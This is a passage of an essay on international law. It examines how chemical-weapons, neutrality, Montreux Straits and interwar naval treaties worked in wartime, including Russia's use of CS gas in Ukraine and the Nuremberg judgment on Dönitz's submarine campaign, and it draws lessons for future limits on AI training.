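There is strong evidence that CS grenades reached Ukrainian positions and that Russian troops dropped them, but the second claim depends much more on Ukrainian investigators. Cyrillic markings alone would prove little, since armies capture each other's munitions. An independent finding would be stronger evidence, and in 2018 the Convention's parties gave the OPCW the power to identify users of chemical weapons in Syria. Ukraine asked for its own attribution mechanism in July 2025. On 25 November 2026, 34 countries, including Ukraine, and the European Union called on Russia to stop and said that the next steps must include identifying the perpetrators (the Kyiv Independent's *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*). The day before, Russia had failed for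 the fourth consecutive time to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia. More than two years after the Illinka attack, diplomatic isolation and sanctions are the main penalties Russia has faced.

The factory evidence also shows a weakness in rules that depend on purpose. Making and stockpiling CS grenades for the police is lawful. Article II exempts toxic chemicals from the definition of chemical weapons only if their types and quantities are consistent with a permitted purpose, so large stocks at the front ought to count as evidence against a government. But armies also employ military police and use CS to train recruits in gas masks, and a government can always say that the stocks are for those uses. An inspector would find it just as hard to judge an AI model's purpose by examining the copy on a server.

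### Expanding bullets

An older rule treats expanding bullets the same way. In a declaration signed at The Hague in 1899, states agreed not to use bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body". The best known was the British "dum-dum", named after an arsenal near Calcutta. Such bullets make larger wounds than ordinary ones, and the declaration's supporters thought ordinary bullets were enough to put a soldier out of action.

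Many police forces use expanding bullets today. These tend to stop in the first body they hit, whereas an ordinary bullet fired in a crowded station could pass through an attacker and kill a bystander. The declaration does not forbid police use, because it applies only in wars between its parties. The Chemical Weapons Convention's main ban covers all uses of toxic chemicals as weapons, so it needed an express exception for the police.

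The two rules also have different purposes. The rule on expanding bullets protects the person who is shot. Unlike riot control agents, the bullets would not be mistaken for the start of chemical warfare, which may be why their limits have been easier to relax. When states made using them in civil wars a crime under the International Criminal Court's statute in 2010, they recorded their understanding that the crime covers only uses meant to aggravate suffering uselessly. This could allow their use in a hostage rescue during a civil war. The United States never joined the declaration and argues that expanding bullets are lawful in war unless they cause unnecessary suffering.

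### A ban on use and a ban on having

Before 1993, the main treaty on poison gas was the Geneva Protocol of 1925. It bans the "use in war" of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", but does not cover making or storing them. France, the Soviet Union, Britain and many others joined with reservations declaring that the Protocol would no longer bind them towards an enemy that used gas first, so among these states it became a promise not to use gas first.

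Governments that reserved the right to retaliate with gas kept producing it so that they could. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship secretly loaded with 2,000 mustard bombs. More than 80 servicemen died from the mustard. The Protocol did not forbid the cargo, which was there in case Germany used gas first. Neither side used gas on the battlefields of Europe in that war, which fits Morrow's finding that fear of retaliation can support a rule. Ethiopia had no gas with which to deter Italy, which attacked it with mustard in 1935–36 although both states had joined the Protocol.

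The Protocol also left it unclear whether tear gas was banned. The English text bans "other gases", while the equally authentic French text uses "similaires" (similar). In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, to declare that the ban covered tear gas. The United States, which was then using the tear gas CS in Vietnam, voted against. Article I(5) of the 1993 Convention settled the question for its parties by explicitly banning riot control agents as a method of warfare.

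The Convention's ban on chemical weapons in general applies equally in peace and war. Its parties undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use them, or to prepare to use them. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a summary by the Indian government's office for the Convention, also lists the duty to destroy existing weapons and the factories that made them. The Convention forbids retaliation with chemical weapons and allows no reservations to its articles.

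Under such a ban, nobody has to decide whether an armed conflict has begun. A shell filled with the nerve agent sarin is illegal in peacetime as well as in war, so inspectors can look for it years before a war. By July 2023 the parties had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. But Syria used sarin and chlorine after joining the treaty in 2013, and evidently had not given up everything it had.

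Even this ban depends partly on purpose, since every large city needs chlorine to treat drinking water. Governments could agree to give up sarin completely because it has almost no peaceful use. They were not willing to take tear gas away from their police, so they banned its use only in warfare.

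## The Montreux Convention: a strait closed to states at war

Under the Montreux Convention of 1936, Turkey must turn back a warship if the ship's country is at war. Warships can sail from the Mediterranean into the Black Sea only through Turkey, so a state outside the war controls passage that the belligerents need. The convention therefore depends less on the belligerents' restraint than does the ban on using tear gas in battle, which an army must choose to obey. In practice, Turkey also decides whether a conflict counts as a war under the convention.

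The Turkish Straits are the Dardanelles, the Sea of Marmara and the Bosphorus, which runs through Istanbul. An international commission supervised them from 1923, but Turkey wanted control back. In July 1936 ten states, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, signed a convention in Montreux, Switzerland, that gave Turkey the commission's functions and let it fortify the Straits. The full text is in the Centre for International Law's *1936 Convention Regarding the Regime of the Straits* (1936).

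### Four sets of rules

In peacetime, warships of all states may pass, within limits that favour the six countries on the Black Sea: Bulgaria, Georgia, Romania, Russia, Turkey and Ukraine. No more than nine foreign warships, totalling at most 15,000 tons, may be in transit at once, and their governments must normally give eight days' notice. Black Sea states may send larger warships through one at a time. Only they may send submarines, and only to bring a new one to its base or have one repaired. Other states may together keep up to 30,000 tons of warships in the Black Sea, or up to 45,000 if the largest local fleet grows, and their ships must leave within 21 days. According to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, aircraft carriers may never pass. The Convention does not say so directly, but none of its articles gives them a right of passage.

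War changes these rules, and the change depends on Turkey's own position.

| Situation | Foreign warships | Limits on Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Peace (Articles 10 to 18) | May pass within the limits on size, number and length of stay | Must let through ships that meet the conditions |
| War, Turkey not a belligerent (Article 19) | States at war may not pass, with exceptions; peacetime rules for everyone else | Must let other states' warships through |
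| War, Turkey a belligerent (Article 20) | Pass only if Turkey allows it | None in the Convention |
| Turkey considers itself in imminent danger of war (Article 21) | Pass only if Turkey allows it, but ships cut off from their bases may return, unless they belong to the state causing the danger and Turkey refuses | Must notify the other parties, and must stop if two-thirds of the League of Nations Council and most of the signatories find its measures unjustified |

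Under Article 19, the warships of belligerents "shall not" pass, so Turkey has no choice about stopping them once a war exists. There are three exceptions:

- A warship that has become separated from its base may return to it. This works in both directions, so a ship from Russia's Northern Fleet may leave the Black Sea to go home.
- Warships may pass where the Covenant of the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, requires it.
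- They may pass to help a victim of aggression under a mutual assistance treaty that binds Turkey and that states concluded within the framework of the Covenant.

The League of Nations dissolved in 1946, so only the exception for warships returning to base still has a clear practical use. Oral (2022) points out in *To Close or Not to Close* that the Soviet Union cared about this exception during the negotiations.

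In a war in which Turkey is not a belligerent, merchant ships under any flag and with any cargo may still use the Straits. A state at war could therefore try to send warships through disguised as merchant vessels. During the Second World War, Turkey searched a group of German warships disguised this way, found weapons and escorted them out.

### From Ukraine's request to the closure

In early February 2022, six Russian landing ships and a submarine sailed into the Black Sea for what Russia called an exercise. Their passage was lawful because there was no war yet. Article 19 could keep out later reinforcements, but not ships that an attacker had moved in before the war.

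Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. Ukraine asked Turkey the same day to close the Straits to Russian warships, and Turkey replied that it could not stop ships from returning to their bases. President Zelensky then publicly thanked Turkey for closing the Straits, but Turkey had not decided to close them and said so.

On 27 February the Turkish foreign minister, Mevlüt Çavuşoğlu, said on television that the situation had become a war. *The Russia-Ukraine Conflict, the Black Sea, and the Montreux Convention*, by the former US Navy lawyer Mark Nevitt in Just Security, quotes him as adding, "Article 19 of the Montreux Convention is clear." Russia avoided the word "war", but Article 19 does not require a belligerent to agree that it is at war.

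On 28 February Çavuşoğlu went further and said Turkey had warned all countries, whether or not they border the Black Sea, against sending warships through. The next day Turkey announced that it had refused a Russian request to bring in four warships because three of them were not based at Sevastopol, the Black Sea Fleet's port in Crimea. Russia accepted the refusal.

Oral questions whether Sevastopol is a lawful base for Russian ships to return to, because Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and states have a duty not to recognise territory seized by aggression. Turkey does not recognise the annexation, but it still treated Russian ships as having a right to return to the Black Sea.

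### Could Turkey keep everyone out?

Article 19 plainly covered the Russian and Ukrainian navies. Turkey also addressed its warning of 28 February to countries that were not fighting, such as the United States and Britain, although Article 19 guarantees passage to their warships.

Overfield (2022), in *Turkey Must Close the Turkish Straits Only to Russian and Ukrainian Warships*, argued that closing the Straits to all warships would break the Convention. Turkey could use Article 21 only if it considered itself in imminent danger of war, and it had neither said so nor, apparently, notified the other parties. He feared a precedent that would let Turkey shut the Straits at will. Raul Pedrozo of the US Naval War College, in *Closing the Turkish Straits in Times of War* (Articles of War, Lieber Institute), agreed that Article 19 did not allow a general closure. He suggested that Turkey might justify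 using Article 21 on the grounds that admitting NATO ships while excluding Russian ones could provoke a Russian attack. But he thought Turkey would have trouble persuading anyone that it was in danger, because it was on good terms with both belligerents.

In *The Montreux Convention and Turkey's Impact on Black Sea Operations* (Articles of War, 2022), US naval officers Adam Aliano and Russell Spivak read Turkey's powers more broadly. They thought Turkey had tacitly used Article 21, which applies when Turkey "considers herself" threatened and sets no outside standard for the threat. They also doubted that anyone could overrule Turkey, because the check in Article 21 needs a vote of the League of Nations Council, which no longer exists. In 1946 the UN General Assembly offered to consider requests to take over the League's treaty functions, but it did not promise to accept them. No government,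 including Russia's, had asked the UN to examine Turkey's actions.

Overfield has the better reading of the text. Turkey has wide discretion to judge the danger, but it must still notify the other parties, and the notice would allow them to object. But Turkey may not have legally closed the Straits to everyone. *Managing Montreux* (De Waal, 2026), which is based partly on interviews with Turkish officials, describes two verbal agreements made in February 2022. Russia agreed not to bring ships of its Black Sea Fleet home, and NATO members outside the region agreed not to send warships in. One official called the arrangement "Montreux Plus".

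If that account is right, both sides gave up rights that Article 19 left them, and Turkey did not need Article 21. Overfield had recommended a similar arrangement that combined a private understanding that NATO states would stay away with a public statement that they were free to pass. Turkey never made that statement clearly, so other governments could not tell whether it was making a request or claiming a power. An informal bargain is also easier to leave than a treaty. In 2023 five Russian authors wrote that Russia could reconsider if NATO put pressure on Turkey.

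### The effect on both navies

Overfield expected the closure to make little difference to the fighting. He cited a count of 14 Russian warships in the eastern Mediterranean, only five of which belonged to the Black Sea Fleet and could return. But Turkish officials later told de Waal that up to thirty ships outside the Black Sea had a right to return.

The closure mattered more as Russia lost ships. On 14 April 2022 Ukraine sank the *Moskva*, the fleet's flagship. Two cruisers of the same class, the *Marshal Ustinov* and the *Varyag*, were in the Mediterranean when the war began, but they were based with the Northern and Pacific fleets, so Article 19 barred Russia from sending them in to replace it. Ukrainian attacks later forced Russia to move ships away from Crimea. De Waal considers the absence of the other Russian ships a significant reason Ukraine kept Odesa, its main port, in the first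 phase of the war. But Ukrainian attacks caused the fleet's losses, and Ukraine might have attacked any ships Russia brought in too. Russia can also move ships in from the Caspian Sea through the Volga–Don Canal, which Turkey does not control.

The same rule has hurt Ukraine. Britain donated two minehunters to Ukraine in 2023, but in January 2024 Turkey refused to let them through because they belonged to a state at war. The exception for warships returning to their bases did not apply, because the two ships had never been based in the Black Sea. They have stayed in Portsmouth, where two more from Belgium and the Netherlands have joined them, although drifting mines in the Black Sea endanger merchant ships of every country. Turkey answered British complaints by pointing to the mine-clearing group it runs with Bulgaria and Romania.

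Russia may have evaded the closure with civilian ships. De Waal cites reports that such ships carried weapons in and out of the Black Sea for a time, though a ship-tracking expert told him in May 2026 that he had not seen any such shipments for a year. Whether these voyages broke the Convention depends on whether the ships were naval auxiliaries, which count as warships, or ordinary merchant ships, which may carry any cargo.

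In July 2026 the restrictions were still in place. Turkish officials told de Waal that Turkey would keep them until there was a durable truce or a settlement, and that a ceasefire would not be enough. Article 19 refers only to a "time of war", so Turkey decided when the closure began and is deciding when it ends. Turkey is also preparing for a future peace, which a naval command in Istanbul would help keep. Fourteen countries have offered to contribute to the command, but only Turkey, Bulgaria and Romania will provide ships.

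### When the gatekeeper decides what war is

The Convention does not define war. Before 2022, according to Nevitt, Turkey had applied the wartime provisions only in the Second World War, when it kept out German and Italian warships. During the Vietnam War, the Soviet Union demanded that Turkey exclude American ships under Article 19, and Turkey answered that the United States was not at war. Turkey did not find that a war existed when Russia fought Georgia in 2008, although it stopped two American hospital ships that year under the ordinary tonnage limits.

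In 2014 Russian soldiers without insignia took Crimea, and Turkey again did not apply the closure. BISI's *Montreux Convention, Bosphorus Strait and the Making of Naval Power* uses the case to show how much discretion Turkey has because the convention does not define war. The occupation immediately gave Russia wartime duties towards people in Crimea under the Geneva Conventions, but Russian warships could use the Straits for eight more years. Russia strengthened its Black Sea Fleet in that time.

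Turkey had reasons to avoid a finding of war. Russia is a powerful neighbour and an important trading partner, and *Russia's War on Ukraine and the Montreux Convention* (Ketenci, 2023) describes a Turkish policy of balancing between Russia and NATO. A stricter trigger would have brought Turkey into dispute with the United States over Vietnam and with Russia over Crimea, and one of them might have turned against the Convention. Turkey's caution may partly explain why the Convention has lasted ninety years without an amendment, but it also meant that the closure did not apply when Ukraine first lost territory.

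The drafters could have avoided part of this problem by defining the event that closes the Straits and still leaving Turkey to establish whether it had happened, perhaps within a fixed number of days. Turkey would then have had to deny a set of facts in 2014, which is harder than declining to call something a war. A country that makes advanced chips or hosts cloud computing might one day have similar control over AI training, and the same reasons to avoid acknowledging a war.

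The Convention has survived partly because the states it restrains also benefit from it. Without it, Overfield argues, the general law of the sea would give all warships a right of transit, and NATO could keep far more ships in the Black Sea. Russia would therefore be reckless to leave. A party must also give two years' notice to end the Convention, which is too long to help in the opening phase of a war. At the end of the Second World War, Stalin demanded that the Convention be scrapped, complaining that it gave Turkey "a hand on Russia's throat". He failed, and his pressure helped push Turkey into NATO.

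Nobody has tested what would happen if Turkey itself were drawn into the war. Aliano and Spivak point out that if Russia attacked a NATO member, Turkey could declare itself a belligerent under the alliance's mutual defence clause. Article 20 would then let it admit its allies' warships and exclude Russia's.

### What other neutral states owe

Most neutral states have no treaty like Montreux and follow general rules that governments wrote down at The Hague in 1907. The ICRC's *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907) contains the rules for war on land. *Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers in Naval War* (1907), the National Security Archive's copy of Hague Convention XIII, contains the rules for war at sea.

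Belligerents may not enter neutral territory or move troops, munitions or supplies across it, and the neutral state must not allow them to. If soldiers from a belligerent army take refuge there, it must intern them. At sea, a neutral state must try to prevent anyone from arming a ship in its ports for use against a country with which it is at peace. A belligerent warship may normally stay in those ports for only 24 hours, and may make only the repairs it needs to be seaworthy. Unlike Montreux, which requires belligerent warships to be kept out, Convention XIII lets a neutral state admit or exclude them, as long as it treats both sides alike.

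Convention XIII forbids a neutral government to supply a belligerent with warships, ammunition or any other war material, but neither it nor Convention V requires the government to stop private exports of the same goods. If the government does restrict them, Convention V requires it to apply the restriction equally to both sides. Under the preamble of Convention XIII, a neutral state should not change its rules during a war unless experience has shown that the change is necessary to protect its own rights. A government that wanted to cut off a militarily useful export in wartime would therefore have a stronger case if it had announced the rule before the war began.

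It is uncertain how much of this still binds states. Convention V applies only if all the belligerents are parties, so much depends on customary law. Davis (2020), in *Bilateral Defense-Related Treaties and the Dilemma Posed by the Law of Neutrality*, relies on a 1996 opinion of the International Court of Justice. The Court said that the principle of neutrality, "whatever its content", applies to all international armed conflicts, subject to the UN Charter, but it did not explain what that content was. Davis also notes that defence treaties may require America's partners to help it in a war that they want to stay out of. They would then have to breach either the treaty or their duties to America's enemy.

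### Cables, data networks and cloud computing

Convention V addresses whether a neutral state must stop belligerents from using its communications networks, a question that now also concerns the internet. Under Article 8, the state need not forbid or restrict their use of telegraph cables, telephone cables or wireless equipment, whether the state or a private company owns them. Under Article 9, any restriction must apply impartially to both sides, and the state must ensure that the companies are impartial too.

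Article 3 bars a belligerent from building a station on neutral territory to communicate with its forces, and from using one that it built there before the war for purely military purposes and never opened to the public.

Lawyers commonly extend Article 8 to the internet. The Tallinn Manual concludes that an army may use public networks for military purposes even if parts of them are on neutral territory. Senders rarely choose the route their data take across borders, and a neutral state could hardly pick out one army's messages. Lawyers disagree more about malicious software sent to damage an enemy's systems. It resembles the munitions that Article 2 bans from neutral territory, but it travels through the same cables as other data. The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual suggests that even this traffic may pass through a neutral state's public networks.

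Cloud computing is harder to fit into the 1907 text, because the provider stores and processes data as well as carrying them. Suppose an army sends drone pictures to a commercial data centre in a neutral country, where software picks out enemy vehicles. Article 8 arguably covers the centre, because it is open to any paying customer, as a telegraph office was. But the centre does part of the army's targeting work, whereas a telegraph office delivered messages unchanged. That makes the centre look more like a base of operations, which Convention XIII forbids belligerents to set up in neutral ports.

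Email and storage fit Article 8 reasonably well, but computing power rented for targeting does not. The neutral government might still have no duty to stop the rental, because Article 7 also lets private companies export anything useful to an army. The case for a duty is stronger if the data centre serves only one army, because it then resembles the closed military station in Article 3.

Equal treatment may be the harder duty to accept. If the neutral government cut off the invader's army, Article 9 would require it to cut off the defender's as well. If a cloud company counts as an owner of communications equipment and dropped one army on its own initiative, the government might have to make it drop the other or take the first one back. Equal rules can also have very unequal effects. A ban that crippled an army dependent on rented data centres would barely affect an enemy that had its own.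 Similarly, the closure of the Straits disadvantaged Russia more than Ukraine, which had few warships to send.

### Arms for Ukraine

Western governments have given Ukraine tanks, missiles and ammunition since 2022. Read literally, Convention XIII's ban on supplying war material makes this a breach of neutrality towards Russia, because the governments themselves are the suppliers.

Some lawyers answer that states may favour the victim of aggression without joining the war, a position often called qualified neutrality. The United States took this view when it armed Britain in 1940 and 1941. The objection is that neutrality law traditionally recognises only belligerents and neutrals, as Davis notes. If each government could decide who the aggressor was, the duty of impartiality would bind hardly anyone. The UN Security Council could identify the aggressor authoritatively, but Russia vetoed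 a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine. The General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5 in March 2022, but its resolution did not oblige states to take sides.

The UN Charter provides a better defence. Article 51 allows other states to fight alongside a country that is under armed attack, if it asks them to. It would be strange if they could send troops but not weapons, and the International Court of Justice has treated neutrality as subject to the Charter. This argument depends on Ukraine's right to defend itself, so it would not excuse sending arms to Russia.

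Supplying weapons does not make a state a belligerent, so British and American warships kept their right of passage under Article 19 even though their governments sent weapons to Ukraine. Turkish drones have played an important part in Ukraine's defence, but this does not make Turkey a belligerent either. Turkey must stay out of the fighting to apply Article 19, but the Convention does not prevent it from favouring one side.

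## The interwar naval treaties: limits on building suspended in war

In March 1936, four months before the Montreux Convention, Britain, France and the United States signed a treaty that limited the warships they could build but let any party at war suspend those limits. Montreux, by contrast, becomes stricter when a war begins. Earlier treaties, signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, had also capped the warships that the main naval powers could build.

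These treaties are the closest precedent for an AI training limit. They limited how much military capability a state could create, measured in tons, regardless of how the state meant to use it.

### The Washington limits

The Washington Treaty set a total tonnage for each of its five parties. The official British text, His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), gives these figures:

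| Party | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers, the most powerful warships of the time. No new one could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The total tonnage limits therefore allowed Britain and the United States fifteen ships each of the maximum size, and Japan nine.

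The treaty also listed by name the capital ships that each party could keep for the time being. Britain, the United States and Japan had to dispose of all their others, including unfinished ones. With a few exceptions, no party could start a new capital ship for ten years. Within six months a party had to make a ship marked for disposal unfit for war, for instance by removing its guns, ammunition and aiming equipment. Within eighteen months it had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a target for gunnery practice.

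A cap on tonnage works only if everyone weighs ships the same way. The treaty therefore defined "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons and stores on board but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Each party had to tell the others when it began a new capital ship or carrier and how large the ship would be, but there were no inspectors to check.

Smaller warships could not exceed 10,000 tons each, but a party could build as many as it liked. The 1930 London Treaty partly closed this gap by setting totals for British, American and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Its first article also barred the parties from starting replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

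### What a state at war could suspend

Under Article XXII of the Washington Treaty, a party fighting a war that it judged to affect its naval defence could suspend most of its obligations "for the period of hostilities" after telling the others that the emergency required it. The others then had to consult about temporary changes to the treaty among themselves. If they failed to agree, any of them could suspend its obligations too, even if it was at peace. All the parties were to meet once the fighting ended.

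Under Article XXII, the state that wanted to be free of the limits also decided whether the war was serious enough to suspend them. A government therefore gained by acknowledging a war, whereas under the Geneva Conventions a government may deny that it is fighting to avoid its duties.

Two obligations stayed in force. Article XIII barred a party from turning a ship that the treaty had marked for scrapping back into a warship, except for a few that the party could convert into aircraft carriers. Article XVII barred a party "engaged in war" from using as its own any warship that its yards were building for another country, or had finished but not yet delivered. Article XVII applied only to a party at war, so its duty began in wartime, even though the treaty as a whole loosened then.

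A country buying warships abroad might want such a rule because in August 1914 Britain had seized two battleships that its yards had built for the Ottoman Empire and added them to its own fleet.

Suppose Britain had gone to war in 1930 while one of its yards was building a cruiser for Brazil, which was not a party to the treaty. Britain could have suspended the tonnage limits and ordered as many battleships as it could afford, but Article XVII would have barred it from sending the Brazilian cruiser into battle. The article covered ships that a party was building for "any other Power", including countries outside the treaty. It would not have required Britain to deliver the cruiser.

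Both exceptions also helped protect the peacetime limits. Without Article XIII, a party could have kept condemned ships as targets and planned to rearm them as soon as war began. Without Article XVII, it could have filled its yards with large orders from a friendly government and taken over the ships when it needed them. A belligerent gave up little by keeping either promise, since it could still build new ships. Article XVII is the nearest precedent for a rule against taking over foreign-owned computing in wartime.

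### Japan leaves in peacetime

The treaty was to last until 31 December 1936 and to continue after that unless a party gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. Under Article XXIII, one party's notice ended the treaty for all five powers, so the limits expired at the end of 1936. Nobody therefore learned whether the parties would have obeyed Articles XIII and XVII in a great naval war.

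Japan could leave by giving notice, without a war, an emergency or the other parties' consent. Any treaty that allows exit by notice has the same weakness, however carefully its wartime rules are drafted, because a government that expects to fight can leave before the fighting starts.

### The 1936 treaty and its suspension

The second London treaty, which Japan did not sign, limited the size and guns of individual ships but no longer set totals for each navy (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). Battleships could still not exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty lowered the limit on their guns to 14 inches, but the limit would return to 16 inches if any party to the Washington Treaty failed to accept the lower figure by April 1937.

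Each party had to give the others, in confidence, a yearly building programme and the details of each ship at least four months before beginning to build it. The parties did not have to publish anything.

The limits began to loosen before the war. Under Article 25, a party could depart from them if a state outside the treaty was building larger ships and the party thought its security required a response. Britain, France and the United States did so in a June 1938 protocol (US State Department, *Protocol signed June 30, 1938*), which raised the limit on battleships to 45,000 tons.

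Article 24 let a party at war suspend "any or all of the obligations" if it considered that the war materially affected the naval requirements of its defence. It had to notify the others which obligations it was suspending. As in 1922, the others then had to consult, and could suspend their own obligations if they did not agree. But the negotiators kept no equivalent of Articles XIII and XVII of the 1922 treaty, so a party could now suspend every obligation. When war came, Britain bought six destroyers that its yards were building for Brazil and used them in its own navy. Article XVII, read literally, would have forbidden this even though Brazil agreed to the sale.

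Britain suspended the whole treaty on 3 September 1939, the day it declared war on Germany. Its note gave the state of war as the reason (US State Department 1939). Australia, New Zealand and India sent identical notes over the next eight days. France also suspended the whole treaty on 10 September, and Simmons (1939), the US chargé in Canada, reported that Canada did so the next day.

Britain's official note to the United States only suspended its obligations, but some newspapers described this as a final break. The Gisborne Herald's *Treaties Denounced* (1939) reported that Britain was "denouncing" (withdrawing from) treaties on the size of warships and their guns, and that it had also notified Russia and Poland.

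The United States, which was neutral, first reminded the other parties of their duty to consult. In a telegram of 21 September, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Bullitt)*, the US State Department told its ambassador in Paris to consult the French government. The ambassador forwarded the French note of suspension and told the French that his government intended to do the same. On 2 October, Secretary of State Hull (1939) gave notice in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* that the United States was suspending all its obligations because several other parties had done so.

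Less than a month after Britain entered the war, the treaty had also stopped restraining the United States, which had the largest neutral navy. Parties accept a building limit largely because their rivals accept one, so a right to suspend the limit in war is likely to release states that are still at peace. The suspension also allowed the United States to transfer fifty old destroyers to Britain in September 1940. Article 22 of the treaty would otherwise have forbidden it to give or sell warships to a foreign navy.

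The limits never resumed. Under Article 24, the parties were to agree on a date for resuming them once hostilities ended, but the treaty was due to expire on 31 December 1942 and the war lasted until 1945. A suspension clause needs to pause the treaty's expiry as well as its limits, or the treaty can expire during a long war before the limits resume.

### Submarine rules made for war

Part IV of the 1930 London Treaty governed conduct, requiring submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships when dealing with merchant ships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship until the passengers, crew and ship's papers were in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was calm enough and land or another vessel was near.

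The five naval powers had already signed a separate treaty on submarines and poison gas in 1922, but it never took effect. A New Zealand parliamentary paper from that year gave "no confident answer" on whether states would keep such rules in a future war. It predicted that any party that broke them would stand convicted of "a grave breach not only of humanity but of public honour".

The negotiators of 1930 gave the submarine rules no end date because they considered the rules a statement of existing international law, according to the introduction in lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936). The rules therefore stayed in force when the rest of the 1930 treaty expired at the end of 1936. A protocol of November 1936 repeated them and invited every other country to accept them. A minister told the British Parliament that 37 countries had joined the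 original eleven signatories by July 1938 (Hansard, 1938). Germany was among the countries that accepted the protocol.

The protocol had no clause like Article XXII or Article 24, so being at war did not allow a state to suspend the rules. The protocol is still in force, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's *Proces-Verbale relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*.

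### How the submarine rules fared

On 3 September 1939, the day Britain suspended its building limits, the German submarine *U-30* torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia* without warning. Germany denied responsibility. The American naval attaché in London interviewed surviving crew and concluded that a submarine had sunk the ship (ibiblio, *USN Chron 1939*). Admiral Erich Raeder, who headed the German navy at the time, later claimed that the submarine's commander had mistaken the liner for an armed ship, and that Hitler had ordered the navy and the Foreign Office to keep denying the attack.

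The sinking of the *Athenia* may have been a mistake, but German policy soon moved away from the rules. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, testified after the war that they had begun it under prize regulations taken almost literally from the protocol. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz* also says those regulations included the London limits. The prosecution argued that unrestricted attacks had begun on the first day and that Germany's references to the law were a disguise. By early 1940, German orders allowed submarines to sink ships without warning in certain waters near enemy coasts, except for American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships. These exceptions suggest that Germany cared at least as much about not offending particular governments as about following the protocol, which protected merchant ships of every flag.

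Britain also made the rules harder for submarines to follow. The Admiralty armed merchant ships, put many of them in escorted convoys and told them to radio their position if they saw a submarine. On 1 October 1939 it announced that it had ordered them to ram submarines if possible. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning risked gunfire, ramming or the arrival of a destroyer.

### The judgment on Dönitz

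In 1946, the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, where British, American, French and Soviet judges tried Germany's leaders, ruled on the submarine campaign. The judges treated attacks on some ships differently from attacks on others, according to the text of the ruling published by PHDN, a French history website.

The Nuremberg judges declined to convict Dönitz for attacking British armed merchant ships, because Britain had made those ships part of its naval warning system. But they found that he had violated the 1936 London submarine protocol by ordering submarines to sink neutral ships without warning in zones that Germany had declared dangerous. Both sides had used such zones in the First World War, so the states that drew up the protocol knew about them and still made no exception for them.

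The judges also found that Dönitz's orders not to rescue survivors were a violation. His lawyer argued that a submarine's own safety came first and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that a commander who cannot rescue the crew may not sink the ship and must let it pass. They did not find it proven that Dönitz had ordered his men to kill survivors, though they called two of his orders ambiguous and deserving of "the strongest censure".

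The tribunal then decided not to base any part of Dönitz's sentence on these violations. It cited a British Admiralty order, announced on 8 May 1940, to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and a written statement by Admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. Dönitz received ten years in prison for other crimes. TracesOfWar's *Verdict Erich Raeder* records that the tribunal made the same finding on submarine warfare against Raeder for the period before he retired in January 1943.

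The judges upheld the rules and found that Dönitz had broken them, though people sometimes remember the judgment as acquitting him because the Allies had done the same. The judges had no power to try British or American officers and made no formal finding against them, but they evidently thought it unfair to punish one side for a practice that both had adopted.

In a speech preserved by Harvard Law School, Dönitz's lawyer argued more broadly that the naval powers had decided not to use criminal law to solve the problems of naval warfare. He pointed out that the 1930 rules left out the criminal penalties the powers had proposed in 1922. The tribunal did not accept that this made the rules unenforceable, but its sentence included no penalty for the violations.

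### Limits on building and limits on conduct

The negotiators let parties suspend the limits on building during war but kept the limits on conduct in force, which suited their different purposes. The Washington Treaty's stated aims were to help maintain peace and reduce the cost of competition in armaments. A party under attack could no longer achieve either by limiting its own shipbuilding, especially if its enemy was outside the treaty. The submarine rules protected sailors and passengers, who were in most danger during war.

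Yet the limits that the negotiators kept were widely broken. The rules required a submarine to give up its main advantage, concealment, before every attack. Fear of retaliation, which may have helped keep gas off Europe's battlefields, was also a weak deterrent at sea. Britain depended on imports by sea, while Germany had few merchant ships on the oceans for Britain to sink in return.

The submarine campaign also qualifies Morrow's finding that states comply better when individual soldiers have less scope to break a rule. Commanders at sea sometimes broke the submarine rules on their own, but the decisive orders came from naval headquarters in Germany, Britain and the United States. Central control lets a government keep a rule, but these governments thought they would gain more by breaking it.

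The naval treaties provide less evidence about limits on building. They do not show that such limits must fail in war, because no belligerent had agreed to keep them in wartime. The Chemical Weapons Convention later banned production in both peace and war, but most of its parties no longer wanted the weapon they were giving up, whereas the naval powers in 1939 still expected to need battleships.

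## Treaties that cannot be left during a war

In September 1939 Britain freed itself from the 1936 naval limits by sending the other parties a note. Several treaties on humanitarian law and weapons prevent this with a wartime withdrawal bar, which delays a belligerent's exit until the war is over. The bar restricts a right to leave that the state has in peacetime, without adding to what the treaty requires.

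### Five versions of the clause

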